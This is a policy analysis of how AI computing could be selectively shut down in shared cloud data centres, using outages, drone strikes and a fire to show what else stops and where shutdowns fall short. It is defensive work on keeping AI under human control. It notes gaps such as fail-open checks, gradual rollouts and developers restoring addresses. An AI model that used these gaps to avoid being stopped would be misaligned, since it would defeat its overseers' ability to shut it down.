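Market share is a rough check where sector data are missing. *The State as Tenant* (Commuri, 2026), a student prize essay, cites Synergy Research Group's estimate that AWS, Microsoft and Google together held 63 per cent of the cloud market in 2025, up from about 58 per cent in 2020. An average government department or haulage firm that rents cloud computing is therefore more likely than not to use one of the three. This inference is weaker because the shares also include spending on AI machines.

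### Why a register cannot show who is next to AI chips

If a Dutch bank runs its payments on AWS, the EU's list of critical providers does not show whether the bank's machines are in Dublin or Frankfurt, because it lists Amazon's European contracting company, which is the same for both. DORA requires the contract to state the regions or countries where the provider will deliver the service and process the data. That might narrow the location to Ireland, or even to the Dublin region, but the region has several zones and a zone can have several buildings.

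A bank may not know which machines its services run on. It chooses a zone, but the provider's scheduler assigns the machine and may assign a different one when the bank replaces a failed server. On Azure, the zone number doesn't identify the physical zone either, because the same number can refer to different zones for different customers.

Even a register that gave street addresses for essential services would not show a shutdown planner whether AI chips run at the same sites. Epoch AI's inventories count only AI chips, so they don't show which essential services run alongside them. Google's public list of zones comes closest to linking the two, because anyone who knew a bank's zone could look up whether Google rents out accelerators there.

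| Source | Who it covers | Most precise location |
|---|---|---|
| ESMA's list | Critical IT providers to EU finance | None, only company names |
| FCA's announcement | Critical IT providers to UK finance | None, only company names |
| ECB's analysis | Large banks' critical outsourcing | Country |
| Cyber Monitoring Centre and Parametrix study | UK companies | Cloud region |
| Hospitals' announcements | Single health systems | Usually the provider |

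A small invented example shows how much the missing information matters. A region has three zones with four buildings each, and two of the twelve buildings, in different zones, contain accelerators. A bank with a single machine, placed at random, has a 1 in 6 chance of sharing a building with them. A more careful bank puts one machine in each zone. Its chance of having at least one machine beside accelerators is

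1 − (3/4 × 3/4) = 7/16, or about 44 per cent.

A bank that spreads its machines across several zones is more likely to share a building with AI than a bank that uses only one zone in the same region. But it is less likely to lose service if that building is shut off, because it still has machines in the other zones. Both banks also share the region's control plane with every AI customer there. The two banks could have identical entries in a register of providers.

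Only the cloud company has the records to tell these cases apart. A government could ask it for a list of buildings that contain both accelerators and machines running critical financial services, but the list would need frequent updates because customers and chips move.

### Services that can move and services that cannot

Sharing a building does less harm if a service can move elsewhere. The quickest arrangement is to run the service in two regions all the time, so that if one closes, the other takes the full load. A cheaper arrangement, called warm standby, keeps an up-to-date copy of the data and a smaller version of the service in a second region. When the first region fails, software enlarges the standby and redirects users to it. With either arrangement, the switch can take minutes.

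The Stack's *Bank of England warns AI could exacerbate concentration risk* describes this kind of automatic switch as only a few clicks away for most financial firms. AWS's reply to the British study makes much the same claim. Both describe what customers could arrange, but neither is evidence that customers have arranged it or tried it under pressure. Warm standby also needs spare machines in the second region when the switch happens. If an operator closed a large shared site, many customers would ask for those machines at the same time.

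A service without a standby takes far longer to move. UTMB announced its agreement with Microsoft 15 months before it switched its health records to Azure, and the switch, the last step of a planned migration, took 19 minutes. WellSpan's move took just over three months. If a shutdown came with a few days' notice, a hospital starting from nothing could not move before it began, although customers with a standby could.

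A service's design can also tie it to one place. WellSpan moved a system to the cloud only if its supplier could support the move and the added network delay caused no problems. A system that must respond almost instantly to equipment on a ward may work from a nearby cloud region but fail from one a thousand kilometres away.

The law can also tie a service to a place, though usually to a country rather than one cloud region. The Reserve Bank of India's 2018 directive on payment data requires payment companies to store that data only in India. Australia's My Health Records Act bars the operators of the national health-record system from holding its records abroad. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area but allows them within it, so an Irish bank could move a database from Dublin to Frankfurt without breaching the regulation.

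The effect of a national rule depends on how many regions the provider has in the country. If there are two, a payment company can keep a standby in the second and still obey the law. If there is only one, the company can spread its machines across that region's zones, but it needs another provider or its own data centre to survive the loss of the whole region. The ECB's figures suggest that changing provider would be hard for most banks' critical functions.

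Moving a service to another region of the same cloud protects it against the loss of data centers, but much less against a shutdown that disables software all the regions share, such as the identity system.

### Services that call an AI model

Some essential services use AI in their own work, so stopping the AI interrupts them even if the operator keeps everything else running. In February 2026 Epic launched AI Charting, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the clinician's notes and suggested orders, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *9 Epic updates in 30 days*. Shutting down only the model behind such a tool would leave the patient's record available, but the doctor would have to type the notes.

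How much harm a shutdown does depends on how well people can work without the model. Doctors can write notes by hand, but a clinic that booked more patients because AI made notes faster to write may fall behind. Customer-support lines will have longer queues. Programmers who rely on AI to write code will deliver updates more slowly, which may not matter for days unless they need to make an urgent repair.

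Losing fraud checks could cause trouble much sooner. Suppose a bank's payment system waits for a model to check each transfer before approving it. If the model stops, the system can hold the transfer, which stops payments even though all the bank's own machines are running. It can approve the transfer without the check, which lets fraud through. Or it can fall back on simpler rules, which someone must have written beforehand and kept up to date.

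The effect on essential services also depends on how much is shut off. A bank that has tested a substitute can switch to it if the shutdown stops only one frontier model. Stopping every accelerator in a region may also stop the substitute, along with older fraud-detection systems that are unrelated to frontier AI but run on the same kind of chip.

Financial supervisors expect this second kind of dependence to grow. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* says the risks are likely to increase, perhaps rapidly, as firms plan to use more advanced AI. In July 2026 the EU's supervisory authorities set out how they expect financial firms to manage the IT risks of frontier AI. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* notes that these expectations also cover models built into services firms buy from other companies.

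AI models that come inside another company's software are the easiest to overlook. Because AI Charting is built into Epic's software, a hospital can start using it without signing a contract with an AI developer. If a government planning a shutdown asked the hospital which AI companies it depended on, the hospital could truthfully answer that it had no contracts with any.

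## What failures of shared control software have shown

There is no public record of anyone testing a large selective shutdown on a shared site. But cloud software fails fairly often, and each failure is an unplanned test of which services depend on the same systems. If a bank's payments and an AI developer's models stop in the same minute, they probably share something. These tests are imperfect because nobody chooses what breaks. The best accounts also come from the providers, who rarely name the customers that lost service. AWS promises a public summary only for large failures, such as one that stops a significant percentage of control-plane requests. In July 2026 AWS listed 18 summaries, going back to 2011, and at least 11 concerned its region in Northern Virginia.

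### The AWS failure of October 2025

The most useful account of such a failure is AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*. The failure began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted until the following afternoon.

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS rents to customers and also uses inside many of its own systems. Programs find it by looking up its name in DNS. The load balancers behind that name change constantly, so AWS updates the addresses automatically. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new list of addresses. Another program, the Enactor, runs as three copies in different zones, and each copy picks up the latest list and enters it in DNS.

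On 19 October one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, a second Enactor had entered a much newer list there. The slow Enactor overwrote the new list with its old one. The second Enactor, which was deleting lists that were many generations out of date, then deleted the one that had just gone into use. This left DynamoDB's address record empty, and none of the Enactors could repair it.

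From that moment, programs that used the public address could not open new connections to DynamoDB in the region. Engineers found the cause at 12:38 am and restored the records by 2:25 am. Customers could connect again by 2:40 am, once their computers had discarded the old DNS answers.

By then the fault had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. In each zone, software managers keep a temporary record, called a lease, for each physical server and renew it by checking the server every few minutes. These checks needed DynamoDB, so they failed and the leases gradually expired. A server without a lease kept running its existing virtual machines, but EC2 did not place new ones on it.

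When DynamoDB came back, the managers tried to renew leases across the whole region at once. The region had so many servers that requests expired before the managers could complete them, and the retries lengthened the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting managers, and by 5:28 am every server had a lease again.

New machines could now start, but many had no working network connection because the system that sends out network settings had a large backlog. Its delays lasted until 10:36 am. Load balancers regularly test the machines behind them and stop sending requests to any that fail. Machines still waiting for their settings alternately failed and passed these tests, so the load balancers kept removing healthy capacity and putting it back. The extra work slowed the tests, and some load balancers then took the capacity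 in entire zones out of service. Engineers turned off this automatic removal at 9:36 am. EC2 had fully recovered by 1:50 pm, and AWS puts the end of the whole event at 2:20 pm, more than 14 hours after the address record went blank.

### Why running machines kept running

AWS reports that machines launched before the failure stayed healthy throughout, which is the aim of its static-stability design. A running machine already has its processor, memory, disk and network settings, and its users' requests do not pass through the manager that holds the lease. In December 2021, congestion on AWS's internal network disrupted parts of the control plane for almost seven hours, but AWS reported that running machines were unaffected and existing load balancers stayed healthy.

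A training job or a hospital's record system could therefore have kept running through either failure, but a working machine can be useless if it depends on a service that has failed. A clinic that kept its appointments in DynamoDB would have lost access to them for almost three hours. Amazon Connect, which companies rent to run call centres, also failed for much of the day. Callers heard busy tones, error messages or silence, and some staff could not sign in.

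Other services fail gradually. Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, gives its machines credentials that expire. When some machines could not renew theirs, Redshift's automatic repair system tried to replace them. EC2 could not supply new machines, so those databases became unavailable, and AWS did not finish restoring them until 4:05 am on 21 October. A large AI job would probably fail gradually too, because accelerators break regularly and the developer could not get replacements. That could take hours or days, depending on how many spare machines the developer already had running.

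### Stopping a chosen machine during the failure

The October failure also raises the possibility that an operator could lose the ordinary means of stopping a single machine while the control plane is failing. AWS reports that a server whose lease had expired needed a new lease "before further instance state changes could happen". Stopping a machine is a state change, so if AWS's wording is taken literally, a command to stop an AI machine at 2 am might not have taken effect.

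That is an inference, because AWS reports no failed stop commands. It mentions a general rise in EC2 errors, which could include failed stop commands, but details only failed launches. The leases also expired gradually, so many servers could presumably still take instructions in the first hours.

AWS mentions machines that terminated during the event, which weakens the inference a little. Some of these terminations began at 7:04 am, when AWS's systems removed machines that its Lambda service was using after failed health checks. Every server had a lease again by then, so these terminations do not show that anyone could stop a machine without one. AWS does not give times for the earlier terminations. On this evidence, stopping a chosen machine through EC2 was probably unreliable between midnight and 5:28 am, but not impossible.

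The developer, or anyone else who could still log in to the machine itself, might have been able to end the program or shut down the operating system. The lease ensures that EC2 registers such a shutdown, so the model would probably have stopped even if EC2's records still showed the machine as running. This works only if the developer cooperates or someone else has the login.

Until 1:25 am, many customers also could not sign in to the website where they manage their AWS machines, and some of these errors affected customers trying to manage regions outside Virginia. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but then blocked legitimate users because a system holding account data was returning invalid responses. A developer who wanted to stop a model in Frankfurt that night could have been locked out of the website and unable to open a support case.

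The provider's own staff can also lose their tools. In December 2021, AWS's operators lost their live monitoring data, and the system they used to install software changes was impaired. They also deliberately worked slowly to avoid breaking the many customer applications that were still running, a concern that operators carrying out a selective shutdown would share. That day they carried out a small selective shutdown themselves, switching off event delivery in the EventBridge service for two hours to relieve the network. Delays in that service continued for about four hours after they switched event delivery back on.

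### A command that removed the wrong servers

A 2017 failure of S3, AWS's main storage service, shows how human error can make a narrow shutdown go wrong. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*, engineers were investigating a slow billing system on 28 February. At 9:37 am Pacific time, an authorised employee following an established procedure entered a command to remove a few servers. One of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed many more servers than intended.

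Some of those servers supported the index that records where each file in the region's S3 storage is kept. Others supported the system that finds space for new files. Both systems needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. Customers could start reading files again by 12:26 pm, and S3 was back to normal at 1:54 pm. Lambda and launches of new EC2 machines failed along with S3. For the first two hours, AWS could not update the status of individual services on its public dashboard, because the software for editing it also used S3.

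The details are almost ten years old, and AWS has presumably fixed those weaknesses. But disconnecting the wrong equipment is still a risk. In July 2025, staff replacing hardware in one of Google's American regions disconnected the switch serving the control plane, according to Google's report as copied by the outage-tracking site Pingoru (2025). Services there had errors and delays for up to two hours.

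After the 2017 failure, AWS changed its tool to remove servers more slowly and block any removal that would leave a system below its minimum capacity. It also began checking its other tools for similar protections and moved up its work to divide S3 into smaller parts, so that one mistake would affect less of it. After the October 2025 failure, AWS announced a comparable limit on how much capacity a load balancer can drop when health checks fail.

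These safeguards protect a hospital from a mistyped command, but they could also hinder an emergency order. Shutting down AI computing means removing a lot of capacity very quickly, which the safeguards are designed to prevent. AWS does not explain in its summaries who could override the safeguards or how long that would take.

Stopping so many machines could also strain the control plane. If an operator stops 200,000 accelerators, with eight in each machine, the system that sends out network settings has to process 25,000 machines. In October 2025 that system fell behind with a backlog that included terminated machines, and ordinary customers' new machines had to wait. A region may have so many servers that 25,000 more changes make little difference, especially if they are spread over several minutes. The AI developer's attempts to start replacements might be a bigger problem than the terminations.

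### Global failures at Google and Microsoft

The AWS failure began in one region, and most of its effects stayed there. Google had a worldwide failure on 12 June 2025. The booking-software company Ventrata copied Google's incident report onto its status page as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

Google uses a program called Service Control to check whether each request to its cloud is allowed and within the customer's limits. On 29 May Google added new code to it, region by region. The code contained a fault that only a certain kind of policy could trigger, so the gradual release did not reveal it. On 12 June, at about 10:45 am Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered the system. Google's software copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

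Google had built a "red-button" that could turn off only the new code. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready after about 25 and finished applying it within 40. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) reproduces Google's first estimate that every region except Iowa had recovered by 12:48 pm. In Iowa so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded their database, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

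The red button is fairly encouraging for selective shutdown, because Google prepared this narrow switch in advance and it took effect worldwide in less than an hour. However, it turned off a piece of code that every customer used. To cut off one AI developer, the operator would first have to find all of that developer's accounts and machines.

Infrastructure already running was again not directly affected, but identity, storage and several AI services returned errors, according to BTW Media, which cites Google's full report. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) includes Agent Assist, which helps call-centre staff, among the affected AI products. BestHub's *What Caused Google Cloud’s Massive June 2025 Outage* lists Claude and OpenAI among the outside services affected, but it is a weak source and does not show how much of either stopped working.

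The same outage disrupted payments and identity checks. Ventrata reported trouble with its customers' payment processing. Persona's *Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025) reports that the company's identity-verification service, the kind a bank might use to check new customers, went down. AI and financial software failed together because both relied on Google to approve their requests.

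Google promised to redesign Service Control to fail open, meaning that requests still go through if one of its checks breaks. This design would have spared Ventrata and Persona most of their trouble. But it could weaken a selective shutdown if the provider were using one of those checks to block an AI developer, because the developer's requests would go through again when the check broke.

Microsoft's failure on 29 October 2025 was in Azure Front Door, a worldwide network of servers that passes users' requests to the right website or application. A faulty configuration change stopped servers across this network from loading properly, according to ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025). *What the Azure outage revealed about internet fragility* (2025), by Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, explains that such a network carries traffic over a single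 private backbone instead of many independent networks.

InfoQ (2025) reports that the disruption lasted nearly nine hours and affected Microsoft 365, the Azure Portal and thousands of customers' websites. The Stack found every Azure region marked "critical" on Microsoft's status page. The disruption also affected a service that companies use to sign in their own customers, according to Centrilogic's *Azure Front Door* (2025). Mintlify (2025), a software company and not a very strong source for this, names Heathrow Airport, Alaska Airlines, Vodafone UK and the Scottish Parliament among the organisations affected.

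The fault was in the route to the applications, so the machines behind Front Door probably kept running. An AI model and a hospital website there would have become unreachable at the same time, while the model's accelerators kept running.

After the repair, Microsoft temporarily stopped customers from making changes to Front Door, including deletions, according to IsDown's *Information* (2025). A moderator on Microsoft's forum told a customer, Podlawski (2025), that the restrictions ended on 5 November. For about a week, a developer who wanted to take a model offline by deleting its Front Door address would have needed Microsoft's help or another method.

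Microsoft had reason to be cautious. Its *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025) reports that Front Door had already failed for more than eight hours on 9 October, after a cleanup operation.

### The outages of 2026

CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) reports failures of several AI services but does not report that banks' or hospitals' ordinary cloud services went down with any of them. Claude had a high rate of errors on 15 April, and its interface for other programs took about an hour to recover. Microsoft's Copilot failed for some users for more than four hours on 1 June. An overloaded database made Google's Gemini unavailable or unreliable for about seven hours on 10 June, and full recovery took almost 15 hours.

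These failures are the best examples here of AI stopping while the rest of the cloud kept running, but they fall some way short of a complete AI shutdown. The Gemini fault was in a database that supports the service, so the accelerators may well have stayed on, and training could have continued.

AI services may also be harder to restart elsewhere than ordinary websites. ThousandEyes, as quoted by CRN, says inference needs scarce, specialised hardware, so a provider cannot quickly add capacity in another region. This slows recovery from an accidental outage, but it would help a deliberate shutdown by making the model harder to restart elsewhere.

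Withdrawing network addresses could be easier to undo. On 20 February a faulty change at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses. Some customers restored their own service through Cloudflare's website before its engineers had finished the repair. An operator using this method against an AI developer would also have to stop the developer from restoring the addresses.

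An incident in Google's Iowa region was close to a test of disconnecting a single building. On 1 September 2026 a technician was upgrading routers in a data centre that serves part of us-central1-b, a zone where customers can rent both powerful Nvidia accelerators and ordinary machines. The plan was to upgrade the redundant routers one at a time over several days. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the technician received the whole list without being told to space out the work, and unplugged every fibre path within 13 minutes.

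The machines in the building lost contact with everything outside it. Google began moving traffic away four minutes after the failure started, and most of the cables were working again about 70 minutes after it started. Customers who had spread their work over several zones could mostly continue. But customers elsewhere in the region had trouble managing their groups of machines for about an hour and a half, and some databases that span several regions slowed down or returned errors.

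The result suggests that an operator can disconnect one shared building without bringing down the region, at least for a few hours. Google does not report whether the building contained accelerators. If it did, a training job whose machines and data were all inside could have continued, so disconnecting a building may cut off a model's users without stopping the computation inside.

A fault on 20 August in Google's Oregon region was less selective. Maintenance on fibre cables reduced network capacity between data centres, and Google's automatic systems failed to move traffic elsewhere. Google Cloud (2026) reports that both the control plane and the data plane had failures for more than two hours. The affected services included disks and identity checks, so a machine could lose access to its data even if no one had shut the machine down. Other regions were unaffected.

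A different failure began in Iowa on 8 October, when a configuration change sent too many uploads to a small group of storage servers. Uploads were slow or failed for 12 and a half hours, and an incomplete attempt to undo the change caused almost six more hours of trouble the next day. Hospitals uploading scans and AI developers saving checkpoints would have had the same difficulty. Existing files could mostly still be read, so a developer could probably have loaded a saved model.

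On 20 October a Google zone in London lost power, and the resulting control software problems spread to the region's other two zones. Regional software kept waiting for responses from components that were off. Customers' backup systems all requested machines in the two remaining zones, which ran short of capacity. As a result, some customers could not create, change or delete resources in the region, although Google says this was not a complete control-plane outage.

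Cutting the power to one site could make it harder to use software to stop AI in nearby buildings, because deleting a machine is one way to stop it. The power cut also did not cancel jobs. Users of Dataflow, Google's service for processing large amounts of data, could not cancel jobs in the zone that lost power until it came back, and the jobs resumed when the power returned. Anyone who stops an AI job by cutting its power needs to make sure that it does not restart when the power returns.

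Google's own Apigee service, which manages requests between companies' programs, should have had one copy of its data in each of the three zones. A scheduling error had put two of the copies in the zone that lost power, so the service failed in some cases for more than seven hours. Even the provider may not know which services will stop when a building shuts down until it checks where everything is running.

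| Outage | AI services affected | Other services affected | What kept working |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | No AI service in AWS's summary; new AI machines probably could not start | Call centres, databases, sign-in | Machines already running |
| Google, June 2025 | Several Google AI services; Claude and OpenAI according to BestHub | Payment processing and identity verification | Existing machines |
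| Azure, October 2025 | Probably any that users reached through Front Door | Airport, airline, telecoms company and parliament according to Mintlify | Probably the machines behind Front Door |
| Claude, Gemini and Copilot, 2026 | The three services, on different dates | None in CRN's account | Apparently ordinary cloud services |
| Google Oregon, August 2026 | Contact Center AI Platform | Storage, databases, identity checks | Other regions |
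| Google Iowa, September 2026 | Possibly accelerators in the building | Databases and ordinary machines | Most services spread over several zones |
| Google London, October 2026 | Vertex AI Prediction, which runs customers' models; speech recognition | Databases and ordinary machines | Other regions |

AI services failed alone when the fault was in software that only they used, and along with other services when it was in something shared, such as the network or the system that approves requests. None of these outages switched off a region's accelerators while leaving its ordinary servers unaffected, so they do not directly test the most important case.

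### Whether customers can avoid these failures

Cloud providers tell customers to expect occasional failures and to spread important work over several zones or regions. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) finds that this would often have helped. AWS, Google and Microsoft all had zone and region outages in 2025, and applications running in only one affected zone or region probably went down. But Google and Microsoft also had outages across many regions, and Uptime Institute thinks even customers who had planned to switch regions during an outage probably lost service.

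The providers' advice worked fairly well in the AWS failure. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia arrived late. The advice would have helped little in the Google failure of June 2025, because Service Control crashed everywhere. In London, some customers who had prepared to switch zones could not do so because there was not enough spare capacity.

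This creates a conflict between speed and safety in a selective shutdown. An operator stopping a dangerous model would want to block it everywhere within seconds. Google's faulty policy spread that fast, and the company's engineers later promised to roll out global changes gradually, with time to catch mistakes. Suppose a company with 30 regions applies the block to one at a time and watches each for ten minutes. The model could keep running in the last region for almost five hours. If the company applies the block everywhere at once, a mistake in it could affect every hospital and bank on the same cloud before anyone notices.

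## What happened when shared sites lost power or buildings

Machines that are already running usually keep running when control software fails, but when a building loses all its power, every machine in it stops, whatever it was doing. Drone strikes shut down several AWS data centres this way in 2026, as a fire did a South Korean government site in 2025. In Northern Virginia, however, large groups of data centres have disconnected from the grid at the same time and kept running.

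### Drone strikes on AWS data centres in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. At about 4:30 pm local time the next day, objects hit an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. The building was part of mec1-az2, one of three zones in AWS's UAE region. AWS reported that the fire department "shut off power to the facility and generators" while it fought the fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

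Less than a day later, a second zone, mec1-az3, was also failing. AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its buildings in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third building, in Bahrain, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the attack and said it was because of Amazon's support for the US military.

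The drones seem to have destroyed few servers directly. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* reports that one site lost 14 racks of EC2 servers. The Czech portal Volný, a weak source that retells Business Insider's account of an internal AWS document, adds that the strike affected five more racks there. A large cloud data centre holds hundreds or thousands of racks, so most machines probably stopped because the building lost power and cooling and water from the firefighting got in.

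The strikes disrupted at least 60 AWS services, including EC2 and S3, in the first days, according to Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that AWS's status page still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted at the end of April.

Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and other platforms also went down. According to Webhosting.today's *Fire and power cuts at an AWS data centre in the UAE* (2026), the bank attributed this to a regional IT disruption and did not directly blame AWS, so a link to AWS is likely but unconfirmed. According to Volný, Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app, moved to another region overnight and announced the next day that it had fully recovered.

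Software companies that sell services to other businesses had more trouble. Kong, whose software manages traffic between programs, tried to move its UAE services to Bahrain, but critical AWS services there were not responding. About 29 hours after the first strike, Kong had restored a read-only version that let customers download their settings but not change them (Kong, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*, 2026). The database company ClickHouse moved its customers elsewhere and stopped offering the UAE region. A month after the strikes, MongoDB, another database company, was still urging customers to leave the UAE and Bahrain regions (MongoDB, *Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026).

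The two AWS regions deteriorated over the following months, according to AWS updates reproduced in *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, a page on Sentivel's outage-tracking site.

| 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Two of three zones badly impaired; the third running, with some indirect faults | One zone without power |
| April | AWS expects repairs to take several months | Damage to a second zone makes the whole region unavailable |
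| September | AWS gives up on data held only in mec1-az2 and continues work on the other two zones | AWS gives up on data held only in this region |
| November | Major outage | Major outage |

AWS plans to replace the damaged infrastructure in the UAE but has not given a date. It has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

### How the power cut compares with a planned shutdown

The fire department's action is the closest known case of a public authority switching off a whole shared site. It cut both the mains and the generators, leaving the machines on batteries, which last only a short time. The firefighters had no reason to distinguish an AI developer's machines from a bank's. Whether a government could order the same cut because of a dangerous model is a separate legal question.

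The hours when only the first zone was down are the best guide to what a planned shutdown would do. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) cites AWS's report that S3 kept operating normally during those hours. Customers with machines in other zones should therefore have been able to continue, but some could not direct their users to those machines.

A customer's service has a public network address attached to a particular machine. If that machine fails, the customer must send an instruction to the control plane to move the address to a spare machine in another zone. *AWS Middle East Outage Hits EC2 and Networking After Data Center Fire* (2026), on the trade blog VPN Central, reports that these instructions did not work because customers could not detach addresses from the failed machines. AWS introduced a way to force the change about 13 and a half hours after the strike. In Bahrain,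 too, AWS had to restore the software that customers use to manage machines and networks in the zones that still had power.

An operator with even an hour's notice could avoid much of this by moving the addresses before cutting the power. It could also copy data out of the building, or at least shut the disks down cleanly. A planned shutdown would not involve structural damage or flooding, so AWS's permanent data loss in the UAE is weak evidence of what a clean power cut would destroy. A planned shutdown also would not normally disable the neighbouring region where customers such as Kong hoped to restart.

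Bahrain gives a rough idea of what longer notice achieves. After the first zone failed in March, AWS began recommending that customers leave, and most had done so before the second failed in April. They had about a month, and the drone strike had given them good reason to hurry. Some still hadn't moved, and AWS later told them that it could not recover their data. A government that gave a week's notice before closing a shared site should expect more customers not to have moved in time.

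The authority that switched off the power also decided when to restore it. AWS could not restart even undamaged equipment in the building without permission. This control would help keep a dangerous model off, but a hospital whose systems run in the same building would have to wait for that permission too.

### What losing a second zone did

TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two zones together broke standard recovery plans, which rely on the zones to back each other up. This is partly because many databases keep three copies of their data, one in each zone, and accept a change only if a majority of the copies confirm it. The database can keep running after one zone fails because two copies remain. If two zones fail, the software on the last copy cannot determine whether the others are dead or just disconnected, so it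 stops accepting changes that could leave the copies with conflicting records.

ClickHouse's clusters in the UAE could no longer take in data once two of the three zones were down. AWS's S3 storage service was designed to survive the total loss of one zone, but after the second failed, customers had high failure rates when saving and reading files. AWS then changed S3's software to work with the remaining equipment. Customers could again save and retrieve new files, but full access to older ones depended on restoring the damaged buildings.

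The third zone still had power, but some services there failed because they depended on the other two. AWS also limited how many new machines customers could start in the region. By September, AWS described the third zone as affected too.

For a selective shutdown, the danger is that the AI machines may be in two zones of the same region. Take the invented region described earlier, with three zones of four buildings each and accelerators in two buildings in different zones. A database keeps one copy in each zone, in a building chosen at random. If the operator closes both AI buildings at the same moment, the chances are:

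- no copy lost: 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, or about 56 per cent
- one copy lost: 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 6/16, or about 38 per cent
- two copies lost: 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, or about 6 per cent.

About one database in 16 would stop accepting changes, and more than a third would keep working with no copy to spare. The operator could avoid most of the harm by closing one building, waiting for the databases to make new copies elsewhere, and then closing the other. But copying a large database could take hours, and the AI in the second building would keep running during that time.

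### What is known about AI in the struck buildings

In its updates, AWS listed its main computing, storage and database services among those that failed, but it listed no AI service and did not mention accelerators. It is therefore unknown whether the power cut stopped any large AI job or any AI work continued in the surviving zone. The strikes are good evidence of which other services stop when a shared site loses power, but they do not show how much AI computing such a shutdown would stop.

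The UAE has a lot of AI computing, but its best-known AI companies are separate from Amazon. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) describes G42 and Core42 as the country's flagship AI computing companies. It also reports that in July 2026 a US rule let eight American companies, including Amazon, equip sites in the UAE with advanced chips without an export licence. The rule came four months after the strikes, so it does not show what Amazon had in its UAE buildings in March.

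The attacks may also make future AI sites there harder to switch off. G42 is leading work on a 5-gigawatt AI campus in the UAE, and the government is considering spreading it across the country, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), which cites Reuters. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that OpenAI was expected to use a fifth of the campus but had not signed a lease by September. Smaller, scattered sites would be harder to destroy with a few drones, but anyone cutting power to stop the AI would also have to reach more buildings at once.

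### South Korea's government data centre

South Korea keeps many government systems in data centres run by its National Information Resources Service. On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out in a server room at the service's Daejeon site while workers were replacing lithium batteries, according to KoreaTechDesk. The site housed 647 government systems, and the fire directly damaged 96 of them (Lee, 2025, *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*).

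The other 551 systems also stopped. Red Hot Cyber's *A single data center on fire, an entire country in digital blackout* (2025) reports that operators shut down hundreds of systems to prevent further damage. So about 85 per cent of the systems that went offline had not burned. The fire disrupted the government's main online portal as well as financial and tax services, according to W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025).

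Recovery was slow even for the undamaged systems. Staff restarted them in sequence and checked that each service worked, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. Asia Business Daily's *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%... 167 Systems Recovered* (2025) reports that 167 of the 647 systems were back by the evening of 8 October. Even if all 167 had escaped the fire, another 384 undamaged systems were still out of service on the thirteenth day.

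*Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025) reports that the government had expected to need up to a month to restore the 96 damaged systems. On 23 October, almost four weeks after the fire, W.Media counted 450 services back out of a total that had grown to 709.

The main reason for the delay was a lack of standby equipment. Only 28 of the 647 systems had backup servers ready to take over, and 19 had backup storage, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). None of the 96 damaged systems had a backup server, so the government had to rebuild them before their users could return.

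South Korea's site was a government data centre, and its customers had far fewer other buildings to choose from than a hyperscaler's customers do. The fire also took down shared network equipment, which staff were still restarting two days later. A clean power cut at an AWS or Google site should be easier to reverse. But even the undamaged systems in South Korea came back slowly, which suggests that restarting a shared site takes longer than restoring its power. Staff have to restart each service after the ones it depends on, and many of those services may not have been started from scratch in years.

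The fire was in a single server room, but the operators judged it safer to turn off the rest of the site's systems too. This also suggests that closing only one room may be difficult in an emergency. Anyone planning to cut power to one AI hall would need to establish beforehand whether the neighbouring halls can keep their cooling and network connections when that hall is off.

### Data centres that left the grid and kept running

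In the UAE, the fire department had to cut both grid power and the generators. Events in Northern Virginia show what tends to happen when a data centre loses only grid power.

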